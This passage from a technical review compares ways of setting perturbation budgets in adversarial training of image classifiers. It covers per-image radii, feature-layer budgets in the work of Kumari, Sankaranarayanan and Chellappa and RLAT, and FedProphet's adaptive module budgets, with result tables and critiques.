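$$f\big(\lambda x_1'+(1-\lambda)x_2'\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2)$$

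The output for a blend of the attacked images should therefore match the same blend of the clean images' outputs. Wang, Ye and colleagues derive that, for small perturbations, the term penalises curvature in the network's response but not change in proportion to the perturbation.

At every layer, the method aims for features that move in a straight line and at a constant rate as a perturbation grows from zero to its full size, as long as the label stays the same. It tries to shape the inner features without perturbing them directly, so it needs no feature budget.

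The gains are modest. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new method raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%, averaged over three runs. An older method that also compares attacked versions of the same image reached 83.4% and 47.7%, and the difference between the two methods is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the new method raised clean accuracy from 56.6% to 58.5% and robust accuracy from 25.0% to 25.7%. When Wang, Ye and colleagues added it to ReBAT, a stronger training method, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%.

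The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 fit in one table, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The baselines for plain adversarial training differ by up to 3 points, so each method is comparable only with its own baseline.

| Method | Its own baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive radii, Yang and Xu | 84.7 / 43.7 | 88.3 / 44.3 |
| Two networks, Wang, Mo and colleagues | 84.3 / 44.4 | 89.1 / 46.1 |
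| Robust Alignment, Wang, Ye and colleagues | 82.9 / 46.7 | 83.7 / 47.9 |

### Protection at the stated budget

Adapting the radius to each image may undermine the argument for an input budget. If the threat model allows changes of up to 8/255 but a training image has a radius of 3/255, training does nothing to protect that image from changes between 3/255 and 8/255. Clean accuracy may rise simply because the network is no longer trained to withstand the full stated threat.

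Balaji and colleagues' ImageNet results show such a loss. They compared a fixed training budget of 16/255 with adaptive radii, using attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong label. These are the figures for ResNet-50, in percent.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 35.8 |
| Adaptive radii | 62.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 39.9 | 22.7 |

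At 16/255, adaptive training lowers robust accuracy by 13 points, more than a third of what the fixed budget achieves. Two larger networks lost 13 and 15 points. Adaptive training does better at 4/255 and 8/255, but someone who expected attacks of that size would not normally train at 16/255. Balaji and colleagues report no ImageNet network trained with a smaller fixed budget, so their results don't show whether adaptive training would do better than that.

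Another method with a radius for each example, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), did worse under AutoAttack. In a comparison that Wang, Ye and colleagues compiled largely from published results, MMA had a clean accuracy of 85.5% and a robust accuracy of 37.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.5% and 49.9% for adversarial training with averaged weights. Adaptive radii may not be the whole cause, because GAIRAT, which gives images near the boundary more weight in the loss, had a similarly low robust accuracy of 37.7%.

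Balaji and colleagues reply that the full budget is infeasible for some images, because a large enough change turns them into images of another class. They argue that a network that keeps the original label after such a change is making a mistake, which robust accuracy at 16/255 counts as a correct answer. This defends their method, but it is equally a criticism of the stated budget. If a change of 16/255 can turn a bird into a deer, the threat model should use a smaller number, and a fixed training budget could then be set to the same number.

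Yang and Xu reply that a well-chosen radius need not reduce protection. Their AutoAttack results support this for plain adversarial training, where robust accuracy at 0.031 rose slightly on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN even though no training radius exceeded that value. The experiment by Wang, Ye and colleagues suggests why. An image that is misclassified under an attack of 0.8/255 would need a margin ten times as large to withstand one of 8/255, so using the full budget on it may make training harder without making the network more robust. Their result covers only images very close to the decision boundary, and robustness fell when they reduced the other perturbations, which is a reason for caution about shrinking radii more widely.

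For unbalanced data, Zhang, Guo and colleagues varied the budget only in training. They tested every class against the same attack, and average robust accuracy rose. The threat model fixes only the test budget, so varying the training budget is legitimate as long as the network passes the test at that fixed budget.

An average can still hide a change in which images the network protects. The stored radii are only for training images, so a user can't use them to tell whether a new image has the stated protection. An attacker who can choose among images will look for ones that lack it.

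## The case for fixed budgets at chosen layers

Supporters of feature budgets point out that when networks are adversarially trained on perturbed inputs, their inner layers are still easy to attack directly. Kumari and colleagues measured this weakness and argued that repairing it would make the whole network more robust, including against attackers who can change only the image. The repair requires deciding which layers to perturb and by how much. A designer can settle both with a rule chosen before training, though in some methods the rule fixes a proportion rather than an absolute amount.

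### How to attack an inner layer

Kumari and colleagues set the budget for layer $i$ from the average effect of an input attack on that layer's features:

$$\varepsilon_i \;\propto\; \operatorname{mean}_x \,\big\|h_i(x)-h_i(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\big\|_\infty$$

Kumari and colleagues found that PGD on the features within these budgets lowered accuracy more than an attack on the image did. This held on all five of their datasets, at layers spread evenly through the network.

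This budget allows larger changes than it appears to, because the $\ell_\infty$ norm records the largest change in any one feature, and the attack may then change every feature by that much. Suppose an attack on the image moves one of 65,536 features by 1 and the others by 0.1, a change with an $\ell_2$ length of about 26. With a budget of 1, an attack on the features can make a change of length 256, ten times as long. So part of the measured weakness comes from the shape of the budget, which includes many changes that no image could cause.

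### Training one inner layer

The remedy is brief extra training on the weighted sum introduced earlier, with weight $\omega$ on the loss for altered images and $1-\omega$ on the loss for altered features. PGD finds both perturbations, and the program recomputes the chosen layer's budget for every batch.

Kumari and colleagues compared this with two controls. One continued ordinary adversarial training, and the other replaced the attack on the features with Gaussian noise. The extra training lasted one to five epochs, depending on the dataset. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

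| Dataset | More adversarial training | Noise in the features | Attack on the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 / 46.2 | 87.3 / 46.4 | 87.8 / 53.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 / 22.2 | 60.3 / 21.9 | 60.9 / 26.4 |
| SVHN | 91.9 / 53.5 | 92.5 / 54.0 | 91.7 / 60.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 91.8 / 16.0 | 91.6 / 17.3 | 89.9 / 20.1 |
| MNIST | 98.4 / 92.9 | 98.3 / 92.2 | 98.4 / 93.3 |

Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on every dataset except MNIST, where there was little room to improve. Noise produced almost none of this gain, so the direction of the feature perturbation matters. Clean accuracy rose by about half a point on the two CIFAR datasets but fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet, so the method doesn't always avoid the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

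On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ version of PGD on the features reached 88.0% clean and 53.5% robust accuracy, about the same as the $\ell_\infty$ version. A single FGSM step on the features gave only 48.8% robust accuracy. One plausible reason is that FGSM's sign step goes straight to a corner of the budget, where unreachable perturbations are most extreme, while PGD can stop elsewhere.

The best value of $\omega$ on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, which gives the loss on perturbed features 80% of the weight. As $\omega$ increased, robust accuracy rose and then levelled off, and clean accuracy began to fall. The gain must disappear by $\omega = 1$, since that setting leaves only ordinary adversarial training.

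All these tests predate AutoAttack, and a network can become more robust to PGD without becoming equally robust to other attacks. Kumari and colleagues partly checked for this by testing examples transferred from another network and two attacks that need no access to gradients. Their method still beat further adversarial training over a range of budgets, which makes the improvement fairly credible, though its size is less certain.

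### Reusing the previous batch's gradients

An earlier method perturbed many layers at almost no extra cost, and its main purpose was clean accuracy. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, took the perturbations from gradients that training had already computed for the previous batch. The first batch goes through the network unaltered. On the way back, each convolutional block stores the sign of the gradient at its features. When the next batch $t$ arrives, the block adds

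$$\delta_l^{t} = \varepsilon\, s_l\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_l}\mathcal{L}^{\,t-1}\big)$$

where $s_l$ is the range of the gradients at that layer. The backward pass for this batch updates the weights and also supplies the signs for the next one. After training, the stored perturbations are gone and the network runs as usual.

The gradient stored for one image thus perturbs a different image. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa want the two images to belong to different classes, so that the perturbation pushes the features towards a wrong class. Random shuffling is enough, because with ten equally common classes, about nine in ten pairs contain images from different classes.

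They applied these perturbations to an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.4%. Accuracy fell to 48.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 21.7% at 0.1 and 14.2% at 0.2. FGSM on the image reduced accuracy to 53.3%, 41.6% and 33.9% at the same values of $\varepsilon$. The stored gradients did almost no harm when the attack added them only to the image, so their strength came from the inner layers. But $\varepsilon$ has a different meaning at each layer because of the factor $s_l$, so equal values of $\varepsilon$ don't make the two attacks equally large. These are also attack strengths at test time. The paper doesn't compare values of $\varepsilon$ in training, which a designer would need in order to choose one.

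The method improved clean accuracy. The average for a 56-layer ResNet over five runs rose from 91.5% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2% to 71.4% on CIFAR-100. AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 56.1% to 59.2%. The method's effect on accuracy under image attacks depended on the size of the attack. The next table gives accuracy under FGSM for CIFAR-10 networks trained without data augmentation.

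| Training | No attack | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 67.5 | 49.6 | 34.7 |
| FGSM on the image | 88.7 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 77.1 |
| FGSM on inner layers | 90.9 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| Stored gradients on inner layers | 91.2 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 68.4 |

Perturbing inner layers gave better results on clean images and under the weakest attack. At an attack size of 0.04 the three methods were nearly equal, and at 0.1 training on altered images was clearly better. FGSM is a weak test for networks trained with single gradient steps, so the robustness in this table may not hold under PGD.

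A smaller experiment suggests why the methods differ. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa trained a network with two hidden layers on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and measured how strongly its features responded to small changes to the image in different directions. FGSM training weakened the response in all directions. Training with the stored gradients mainly weakened it in directions where it was already small, so the network could still use the large differences between images. Clean accuracy was 39.5% with ordinary training, 40.5% with FGSM and 43.3% with the stored gradients.

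### How RLAT replaces a hard limit with several easy ones

Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) uses a formula to set a budget for each chosen layer. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) designed it for common corruptions, accidental damage to an image such as noise or distortion. They found that pixel norms measure such damage poorly. For several corruptions, especially elastic distortion, the $\ell_2$ distance from the clean image shrinks as the damage gets worse.

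This happens less often with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance that compares the features of two images inside a network:

$$d(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\big\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l$ stands for the features at layer $l$, usually normalised, and $\alpha_l$ for that layer's weight. Adversarial training with an LPIPS budget would look for the image change $\delta$ that maximises the loss subject to $d(x,x+\delta)\le\varepsilon$. PGD would have to bring the image back within this budget after every step, but no simple operation finds the nearest image within a given LPIPS distance.

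The problem becomes easier if one treats the feature changes as variables. The limit is then

$$\sum_l \alpha_l\|\delta_l\|_2^2\le\varepsilon^2,\qquad \delta_l=\phi_l(x+\delta)-\phi_l(x)$$

The equation on the right requires every feature change to be reachable and all of them to come from the same image. RLAT drops this equation and replaces the joint limit with a separate one for each layer, $\|\delta_l\|_2\le\varepsilon_l$. If a perturbation exceeds its limit, the program only has to shorten that vector.

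The relaxed problem can still protect against the original one. Suppose that LPIPS uses the unnormalised features of the network in training, so $\phi_l=h_l$. An image within the LPIPS budget can move the features at layer $l$ by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\alpha_l}$, and the later layers see the image only through those features. Therefore

$$\max_{d(x,x+\delta)\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta_l\|_2\le\varepsilon/\sqrt{\alpha_l}}\mathcal{L}\big(g_l(h_l(x)+\delta_l),y\big)$$

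If training makes the right-hand side small, the left-hand side is small too. Perturbing more layers cannot lower the right-hand side, because the attack can leave the extra perturbations at zero.

A single gradient step then approximates the maximum, much as in FGSM. If the loss is nearly linear, the best perturbation at each layer points along the gradient and has length $\varepsilon_l$, and the loss rises by about

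$$\sum_l \varepsilon_l\,\big\|\nabla_{h_l}\mathcal{L}\big\|_2$$

One backward pass provides all these gradients.

### The rule for the layer budgets

The relaxation doesn't determine the values of $\varepsilon_l$. If layer $l$ has $d_l$ features and the image has $d_0$ values, RLAT uses

$$\varepsilon_l=\frac{\varepsilon}{l}\cdot\frac{d_l}{d_0}$$

so the designer has to choose only $\varepsilon$. In their published code, Kireev and colleagues use 0.08 for CIFAR-10.

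The next table applies this formula to ResNet-18 in its usual form for CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values. It treats the first convolution and the four stages as the five layers. The budgets depend on where the count starts, so the table gives them for a count from the first convolution and for a count from the image. The last column uses the count from the first convolution. It divides the typical change in one feature, $\varepsilon_l/\sqrt{d_l}$, by the corresponding change in a pixel value for an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ at the image.

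| Output of | Features | $\varepsilon_l$, first convolution is $l=1$ | $\varepsilon_l$, image is $l=1$ | Change per feature, relative to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 65,536 | 1.71 | 0.85 | 4.6 |
| Stage 1 | 65,536 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Stage 2 | 32,768 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| Stage 3 | 16,384 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Stage 4 | 8,192 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

With either count, the budget falls with depth and is 24 to 40 times as large after the first convolution as after the last stage.

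The ratio of dimensions is a surprising choice for an $\ell_2$ budget. If each of $d$ features changes by the same amount $a$, the perturbation has length $a\sqrt d$. Keeping the typical change per feature constant therefore requires multiplying $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{d_l/d_0}$, which is 4.6 for the first convolution. RLAT multiplies it by 21.3. That factor would be right for the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes, but for $\ell_2$ it allows larger changes per feature in layers with more features. The division by $l$ partly offsets this.

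The square root is not strongly justified either, because features in different layers have no common scale. Neither version depends on the weights $\alpha_l$ or on how much the network amplifies a perturbation, so neither guarantees that the relaxed problem covers the original LPIPS budget. The rule is best seen as a heuristic and judged by its results.

*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) instead gives later layers larger budgets. It multiplies the budget at layer $l$ of $L$ by $\beta^{L-l}$, with $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta$ is one half and there are five layers, the first layer's budget is a sixteenth of the last one's. Li's reason is that a perturbation at an early layer passes through more layers, which may enlarge it. One possible reason for RLAT's opposite pattern is that it perturbs several layers at once. Its deep layers already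 receive whatever the attack added earlier, so they may need smaller perturbations of their own.

Li's experiments can't show which pattern is better. Li aims to improve accuracy on clean or unfamiliar images, not resistance to attacks, and the main experiments perturb a single fixed layer. With one layer, $\beta^{L-l}$ only rescales the basic budget, which Li already tunes on validation data along with $\beta$.

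### What RLAT gained against corruptions

On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues report that RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 83.4% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training at the input. On clean images, RLAT reached 93.1% and the input method 93.6%. The layer budgets therefore raised accuracy by 0.7 points on corrupted images and lowered it by 0.5 points on clean ones. They also found that RLAT improved results further when combined with several data augmentation methods.

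These numbers are weak evidence about robust accuracy as measured in the other experiments. Corruptions aren't chosen to make the network fail, and the budgets that suit them are much smaller. The $\ell_2$ budget at the input was 0.1, a typical change of less than half a pixel level in each colour value. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 allows a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.22, more than twice as long.

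A budget of 8/255 would probably be far too large for this purpose. The network that Tsipras and colleagues trained at 8/255 was 79.6% accurate on clean images, which is lower than RLAT's accuracy on damaged images. This comparison is rough, because their networks differ from Kireev and colleagues' in other ways. But Kireev and colleagues stress that adversarial training at the input is a strong baseline only with a suitable budget. Comparing RLAT with an input method at 8/255 would have made the layer budgets look much better than they are.

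They also warn that networks trained on images with Gaussian noise of one fixed strength can become too specialised in that strength and then do badly on other corruptions. Adding the noise to only half of each batch reduces the problem. The experiment concerns random noise at the input, but it is a reason to test networks trained with a fixed feature budget at perturbation sizes other than the one used in training.

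### Choosing the layers

In experiments on natural images, very early layers are rarely the best place for a perturbation, but the best layer differs between experiments. Kumari and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that robust accuracy rose as they perturbed deeper layers, then fell near the output. This roughly matches the pattern of weakness they had measured across layers.

The best layer on their scale was the eleventh for CIFAR-10, the tenth for SVHN and the seventh for CIFAR-100, although the networks had nearly the same architecture. On MNIST, with a smaller network, it was the second. The results in their table come from the best layer for each dataset, which could make the method look better than it would in ordinary use. But when they chose at random among four layers at every training step, the CIFAR-10 network still reached 53.5% robust accuracy under the standard PGD test, compared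 with 53.8% for the best layer. Clean accuracy was 87.3%, half a point lower than with the best layer. The exact choice of layer seems to matter little on CIFAR-10, as long as the candidates are reasonable.

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa perturbed a growing set of layers in VGG, a plain convolutional network, starting with those nearest the image. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.4% without perturbations and 89.5% with the earliest layers perturbed. As they included deeper layers, it rose to 89.6%, 90.2%, 91.1% and finally 91.3%. Each step perturbed more layers as well as deeper ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether perturbing the deep layers alone would have been enough. Li's results suggest that it might be, because a layer in the middle or later part of the network usually worked best, and perturbing several layers, each with its own limit, added little and slowed training.

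A designer can also choose layers by measuring their vulnerability first. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) sends clean and altered images through a trained network and computes the relative error in each layer's features. It then lists the most vulnerable layers and uses that list in adversarial training. This requires one set of measurements instead of a search over layers, but further training can change which layers are most vulnerable.

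### What a fixed rule saves, and what it misses

With a formula such as RLAT's, the designer only has to search for one number, $\varepsilon$, to set the budgets, but has to repeat the search for new data. Kireev and colleagues use 0.08 for CIFAR-10 but 0.02 for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, so layer sizes alone don't give a budget that suits both datasets.

The larger difficulty is the rescaling described earlier, in which a layer's features grow by a factor $c$ and the next layer cancels the growth. This leaves the number of features unchanged but affects the rules in different ways.

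| Rule | Budget after the features grow by a factor $c$ | Budget relative to the features |
|---|---|---|
| RLAT, without normalised features | Unchanged | Divided by $c$ |
| Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa | Divided by $c$ | Divided by $c^2$ |
| Kumari and colleagues | Multiplied by $c$ | Unchanged |

The second row follows from the factor $s_l$. If a feature is ten times as large, a given change in it has a tenth of the effect on the loss, so its gradient is a tenth as large. Because the perturbation is scaled by the range of the gradients, it shrinks as the features grow. It also shrinks as the network fits its training images, because gradients tend to fall along with the loss. This may suit a method meant to improve clean accuracy, but it has the unintended effect of weakening the perturbation late in training.

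Kumari and colleagues' rule avoids the problem with little extra computation, since their program already runs the attacked images through the network. But the ratio of the budget to the measured change stays at the value the designer set, even if the feature attack starts to reduce clean accuracy too much, as may have happened on Restricted ImageNet.

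## The case for adjusting each module's budget during training

FedProphet, the method of Tang and colleagues, monitors clean and robust accuracy during training and adjusts each module's budget in response, which a rule fixed before training can't do. The choice of budget is unusually important in FedProphet because it trains the modules one after another, and a later module gets most of its protection from the feature perturbations it trains on.

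### Why FedProphet trains one module at a time

In federated learning, many devices train a shared network without handing over their data. A server sends the network to some of the devices, each trains it for a few steps on its own examples, and the server averages the resulting weights. Federated learning is hard to combine with adversarial training, which needs a large network to be both accurate and robust. Tang and colleagues report that federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a large network 79.7% clean and 56.8% robust accuracy, and a small one 66.6% and 54.3%. On Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs in 256 classes, the large network reached 46.6% and 17.8%, and the small one 25.6% and 13.5%.

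Training a network takes much more memory than running it, because the backward pass uses the intermediate results of every layer. A device that can't hold them all has to keep moving data between memory and storage, which is slow. If it trains only one module, it has to hold only that module's intermediate results.

A module in the middle of a network has no labels of its own, so it needs a temporary output. The usual solution, described in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018), is to attach a small auxiliary classifier to the layer being trained and train the two together, with all earlier layers fixed. The trained layer's outputs then become the next layer's inputs. FedProphet does the same with modules, using a single linear layer as the auxiliary classifier.

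The server forms the modules by going through the network from the image onwards, adding layers to each module until the next layer would exceed the memory of the smallest device. This splits VGG16, a 16-layer network for CIFAR-10, into seven modules, the first of which has two convolutions. ResNet34, the network for Caltech-256, also splits into seven, but its first module has only one convolution. Tang and colleagues report that the method uses 80% less memory than training the whole network at once and is 1.9 to 10.8 times as fast, depending on the dataset and the devices.

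### From robust modules to a robust network

Write $z_m$ for the features that leave module $m$, with $z_0$ as the image, and $F_m$ for the function that the module computes, so that $z_m = F_m(z_{m-1})$. The budget for module $m$ is $\varepsilon_{m-1}$, because it limits the change in the features that enter. Proposition 1 of the paper gives a condition under which robust modules make a robust network. Every module except the last must satisfy

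$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{m-1}}\big\|F_m(z_{m-1}+\delta)-F_m(z_{m-1})\big\|\le\varepsilon_m$$

and the last module's loss must rise by no more than $c_M$ under any change of its input up to $\varepsilon_{M-1}$. The loss of the whole network then rises by no more than $c_M$ under any allowed change of the image.

The proof bounds the perturbation at each module in turn. Suppose the input budget is 1, the first module turns a change of size up to 1 into one of at most 3, and the second turns that into one of at most 5. If no change of size up to 5 in the input to the third and last module can raise the loss by more than $c_M$, then no allowed change to the image can either.

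To meet the condition, training has to limit how far each module's output moves. Penalising the movement directly would require storing intermediate results for both the clean and the altered features, and these devices are short of memory. Tang and colleagues note that the direct penalty doubles the batch size.

Their alternative is to limit the movement through the auxiliary loss $\ell_m$, which the program has to compute anyway. Lemma 1 requires this loss to be $\mu$-strongly convex in the module's output, which means that it curves upwards at least as steeply as $\tfrac{\mu}{2}r^2$ as the output moves a distance $r$. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient of the loss at the clean output. Moving the output by $r$ then changes the loss by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}r^2-gr$. If adversarial training has ensured that no allowed perturbation raises the loss by more than $c_m$, it follows that

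$$\tfrac{\mu}{2}r^2-gr\le c_m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r\le\frac{g}{\mu}+\sqrt{\frac{2c_m}{\mu}+\frac{g^2}{\mu^2}}$$

With $\mu=0.5$, $g=0.1$ and $c_m=0.2$, the output can move by at most 1.12.

Cross-entropy on a linear layer is convex but not strongly convex. With ten classes, the auxiliary classifier computes ten scores from thousands of features, and a feature change that leaves all ten scores alone doesn't affect the auxiliary loss, however large it is. A later module might still react to it. Tang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the size of the output, and module $m$ trains on

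$$\min\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{m-1}}\;\ell_{CE}\big(\theta_m^\top F_m(z_{m-1}+\delta)+b_m,\;y\big)+\frac{\mu}{2}\big\|F_m(z_{m-1}+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\theta_m$ and $b_m$ are the weights and constants of the auxiliary classifier and the minimum is over these and the module's own weights.

In the main experiments $\mu$ was only $10^{-5}$. With the same $g$ and $c_m$ as before, the lemma's bound on the output's movement is then about 20,000, which is too large to be a usable budget. Larger values of $\mu$ weren't practical, because from $10^{-4}$ upwards the penalty interfered with training and reduced both accuracies. Between zero and $10^{-5}$, raising $\mu$ slightly reduced the measured movement and slightly raised robust accuracy. Tang and colleagues explain the small effect by saying that cross-entropy on a linear layer is already strongly convex around most inputs. With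 ten classes, that can hold in at most nine directions, so the explanation doesn't cover the thousands of other directions. The lemma is a reason to expect adversarial training with this penalty to restrain the movement, but the budgets have to be set from measurements.

Separate training has another cost. A module that learns to serve its auxiliary classifier may not learn what the later modules need. Lemma 2 limits the mismatch between the gradient of the auxiliary loss $\ell_m$ and that of the whole network's loss $\ell$:

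$$\big\|\nabla_{w_m}\ell-\nabla_{w_m}\ell_m\big\|_2\le\Big\|\frac{\partial z_m}{\partial w_m}\Big\|_2\sqrt{2(c_m+c_M)(\beta_m+\beta_m')}$$

Here $w_m$ is the module's weights, and $\beta_m$ and $\beta_m'$ bound how quickly the gradients of the two losses change with $z_m$. The constants $c_m$ and $c_M$ now bound how much each loss can rise when $z_m$ moves by up to $\varepsilon_m$. If both losses are nearly flat around the clean features, their gradients are both small, so they can't differ by much.

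The proof evaluates the two losses at a perturbation whose length is the gradient difference at $z_m$ divided by $\beta_m+\beta_m'$. This works only if that length is at most $\varepsilon_m$, a condition the lemma doesn't include. Even a steep loss rises very little over a tiny distance, so a module can be robust to a very small feature budget and still have a large gradient. Small budgets therefore weaken this guarantee as well as the protection against attacks.

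### The adjustment rule

Proposition 1 sets each module's budget large enough to cover the largest change in the previous module's output on any input. Tang and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient but not necessary. It makes the budgets too large because it combines worst cases that never occur together, as the product of layer constants does. Adaptive Perturbation Adjustment starts from a measured average instead.

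When module $m-1$ is finished, the server fixes its weights. The devices then attack the features entering that module, within its final budget $\varepsilon^*_{m-2}$, and record the largest movement of its output that they find for each training example:

$$d_{m-1}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon^*_{m-2}}\big\|F_{m-1}(z_{m-2}+\delta)-F_{m-1}(z_{m-2})\big\|_2$$

The budget for module $m$ in training round $t$ is the average of these values multiplied by a factor $\alpha$:

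$$\varepsilon_{m-1}^{(t)}=\alpha_{m-1}^{(t)}\;\operatorname{mean}\big(d_{m-1}\big)$$

The earlier modules no longer change, so the features entering module $m$ keep the same scale while it trains. Module $m$ therefore can't weaken the attack by enlarging those features, as a network can when all its layers train together.

Each measurement starts from the previous module's reduced budget, so the effect of $\alpha$ accumulates. Suppose every module doubles the perturbation that enters it and the input budget is 1. The seventh module's budget would be 64 if each budget covered the full movement, but only 1 with $\alpha=0.5$ throughout.

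After each round, the server measures the clean accuracy $C_m$ and robust accuracy $A_m$ of the modules up to and including $m$ on validation data. It compares their ratio with the final ratio of the previous stage, $C^*_{m-1}/A^*_{m-1}$:

$$\alpha^{(t)}_{m-1}=\begin{cases}\alpha^{(t-1)}_{m-1}+0.1 & \text{if } C_m/A_m>1.05\;C^*_{m-1}/A^*_{m-1}\\ \alpha^{(t-1)}_{m-1}-0.1 & \text{if } C_m/A_m<0.95\;C^*_{m-1}/A^*_{m-1}\\ \alpha^{(t-1)}_{m-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

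A high ratio means robust accuracy is low compared with clean accuracy, so the server raises the budget. The first module keeps its preset input budget, usually 8/255 for these datasets, and that module's ratio becomes the starting target.

In an invented example, the previous stage ended at 80% clean and 58% robust accuracy. The ratio is 1.38, and 5% on either side gives a band from 1.31 to 1.45. The average movement is 2.0 and $\alpha$ starts at 0.3, so the first budget is their product, 0.6.

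| Round | Clean / robust accuracy | Ratio | $\alpha$ after the round | Next budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 / 52 | 1.52 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 78 / 53 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 77 / 56 | 1.38 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 76 / 59 | 1.29 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The first two rounds are above the band, so $\alpha$ rises. The third is inside it. The fourth is below it, so the budget shrinks again.

Kumari and colleagues also set the feature budget in proportion to a measured movement, but they chose the proportion in advance and measured the effect of an attack on the image. FedProphet measures the effect of perturbing the previous module's input features, which can include changes that no image could cause. The accuracy check partly compensates for this, because it covers the whole chain from the image to the module in training. If these unreachable perturbations greatly reduce clean accuracy and add little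 robustness against image attacks, the check will measure both effects. However, the server uses only the ratio of the two accuracies, so it may not adjust the budget correctly.

### What the adjustment changed

Tang and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated devices, ten of which took part in each round. On each device, 80% of the examples came from about a fifth of the classes, and this skew makes the task harder than ordinary training on the same images. The devices varied evenly in memory and speed in the balanced setting, and weak devices were more common in the unbalanced setting.

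The experiments also varied FedProphet's other server component, which gives devices with spare capacity several modules to train together. The loss is then computed later in the network and is closer to the final loss. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, in percent.

| Dataset and devices | With budget adjustment | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 77.79 / 59.22 | 79.04 / 56.98 |
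| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 76.47 / 59.51 | 77.02 / 58.01 |
| CIFAR-10, one module per device | 71.66 / 57.18 | 71.68 / 57.34 |
| Caltech-256, balanced | 45.04 / 19.74 | 59.99 / 10.80 |
| Caltech-256, unbalanced | 43.39 / 14.93 | 53.64 / 8.06 |
| Caltech-256, one module per device | 14.67 / 7.93 | 25.17 / 4.38 |

On CIFAR-10 with balanced devices, the adjustment raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. When each device trained only one module, the adjustment made almost no difference.

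The effect on Caltech-256 was much larger. Robust accuracy rose by 8.9 points, to nearly twice its former level, and clean accuracy fell by 15 points. The ratio of clean to robust accuracy was 5.6 without the adjustment and 2.3 with it. The budgets without adjustment were evidently too small for this dataset, and a rule that reacts to a high ratio corrects exactly that error. (The paper's main comparison gives slightly different figures for the adjusted network on balanced devices, 47.07% and 19.10%.)

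Tang and colleagues conclude that the adjustment gives a better trade-off, but clean accuracy fell in every row of the table, so the results show a different trade-off and not necessarily a better one. A designer who cares mainly about clean accuracy would prefer the network without adjustment. Showing that adjustment is better would require training with several fixed values of $\alpha$ and finding that none matches the adjusted network on both measures, but the ablation includes only one setting without adjustment.

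The large network trained as a whole is a useful reference because it needs no feature budget. Its accuracy and robustness are close to the adjusted result on Caltech-256 (46.6% and 17.8%) and almost match the result without adjustment on CIFAR-10 (79.7% and 56.8%). So adaptive budgets let a network trained in pieces keep roughly the accuracy and robustness of one trained whole with an input budget. That is valuable on a device with little memory, but it is much weaker evidence that someone who can train the whole network should perturb its features.

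The budgets usually started low and rose while each module trained. Tang and colleagues found that a small initial $\alpha$, such as 0.3, stabilised training. The experiments don't separate the benefit of raising the budget gradually from the benefit of checking accuracy, and a schedule that raised $\alpha$ from 0.3 to a fixed final value might have done as well.

They also varied the memory limit, and therefore the number of modules. Accuracy changed little, and in some cases training with several modules gave higher robust accuracy than joint training.

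### Weaknesses of the accuracy ratio

Because the server uses only the ratio of clean to robust accuracy, both could halve, from 80% and 58% to 40% and 29%, without any change in the budget. The server could also reduce the budget of a module that had improved. In the example above, a module that reached 82% clean and 64% robust accuracy would be better than its predecessor on both measures, but its ratio of 1.28 would be below the band.

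A more serious problem arises if the budget is already too large. The rule relies on a larger budget lowering the ratio, but once the perturbed features of different classes overlap, a further increase may reduce both accuracies. If they fall from 77% and 52% to 70% and 45%, the ratio rises from 1.48 to 1.56, and the server raises $\alpha$ again. Starting from a small value makes this less likely, because the budget approaches the suitable range from below, but the formula has no upper limit.

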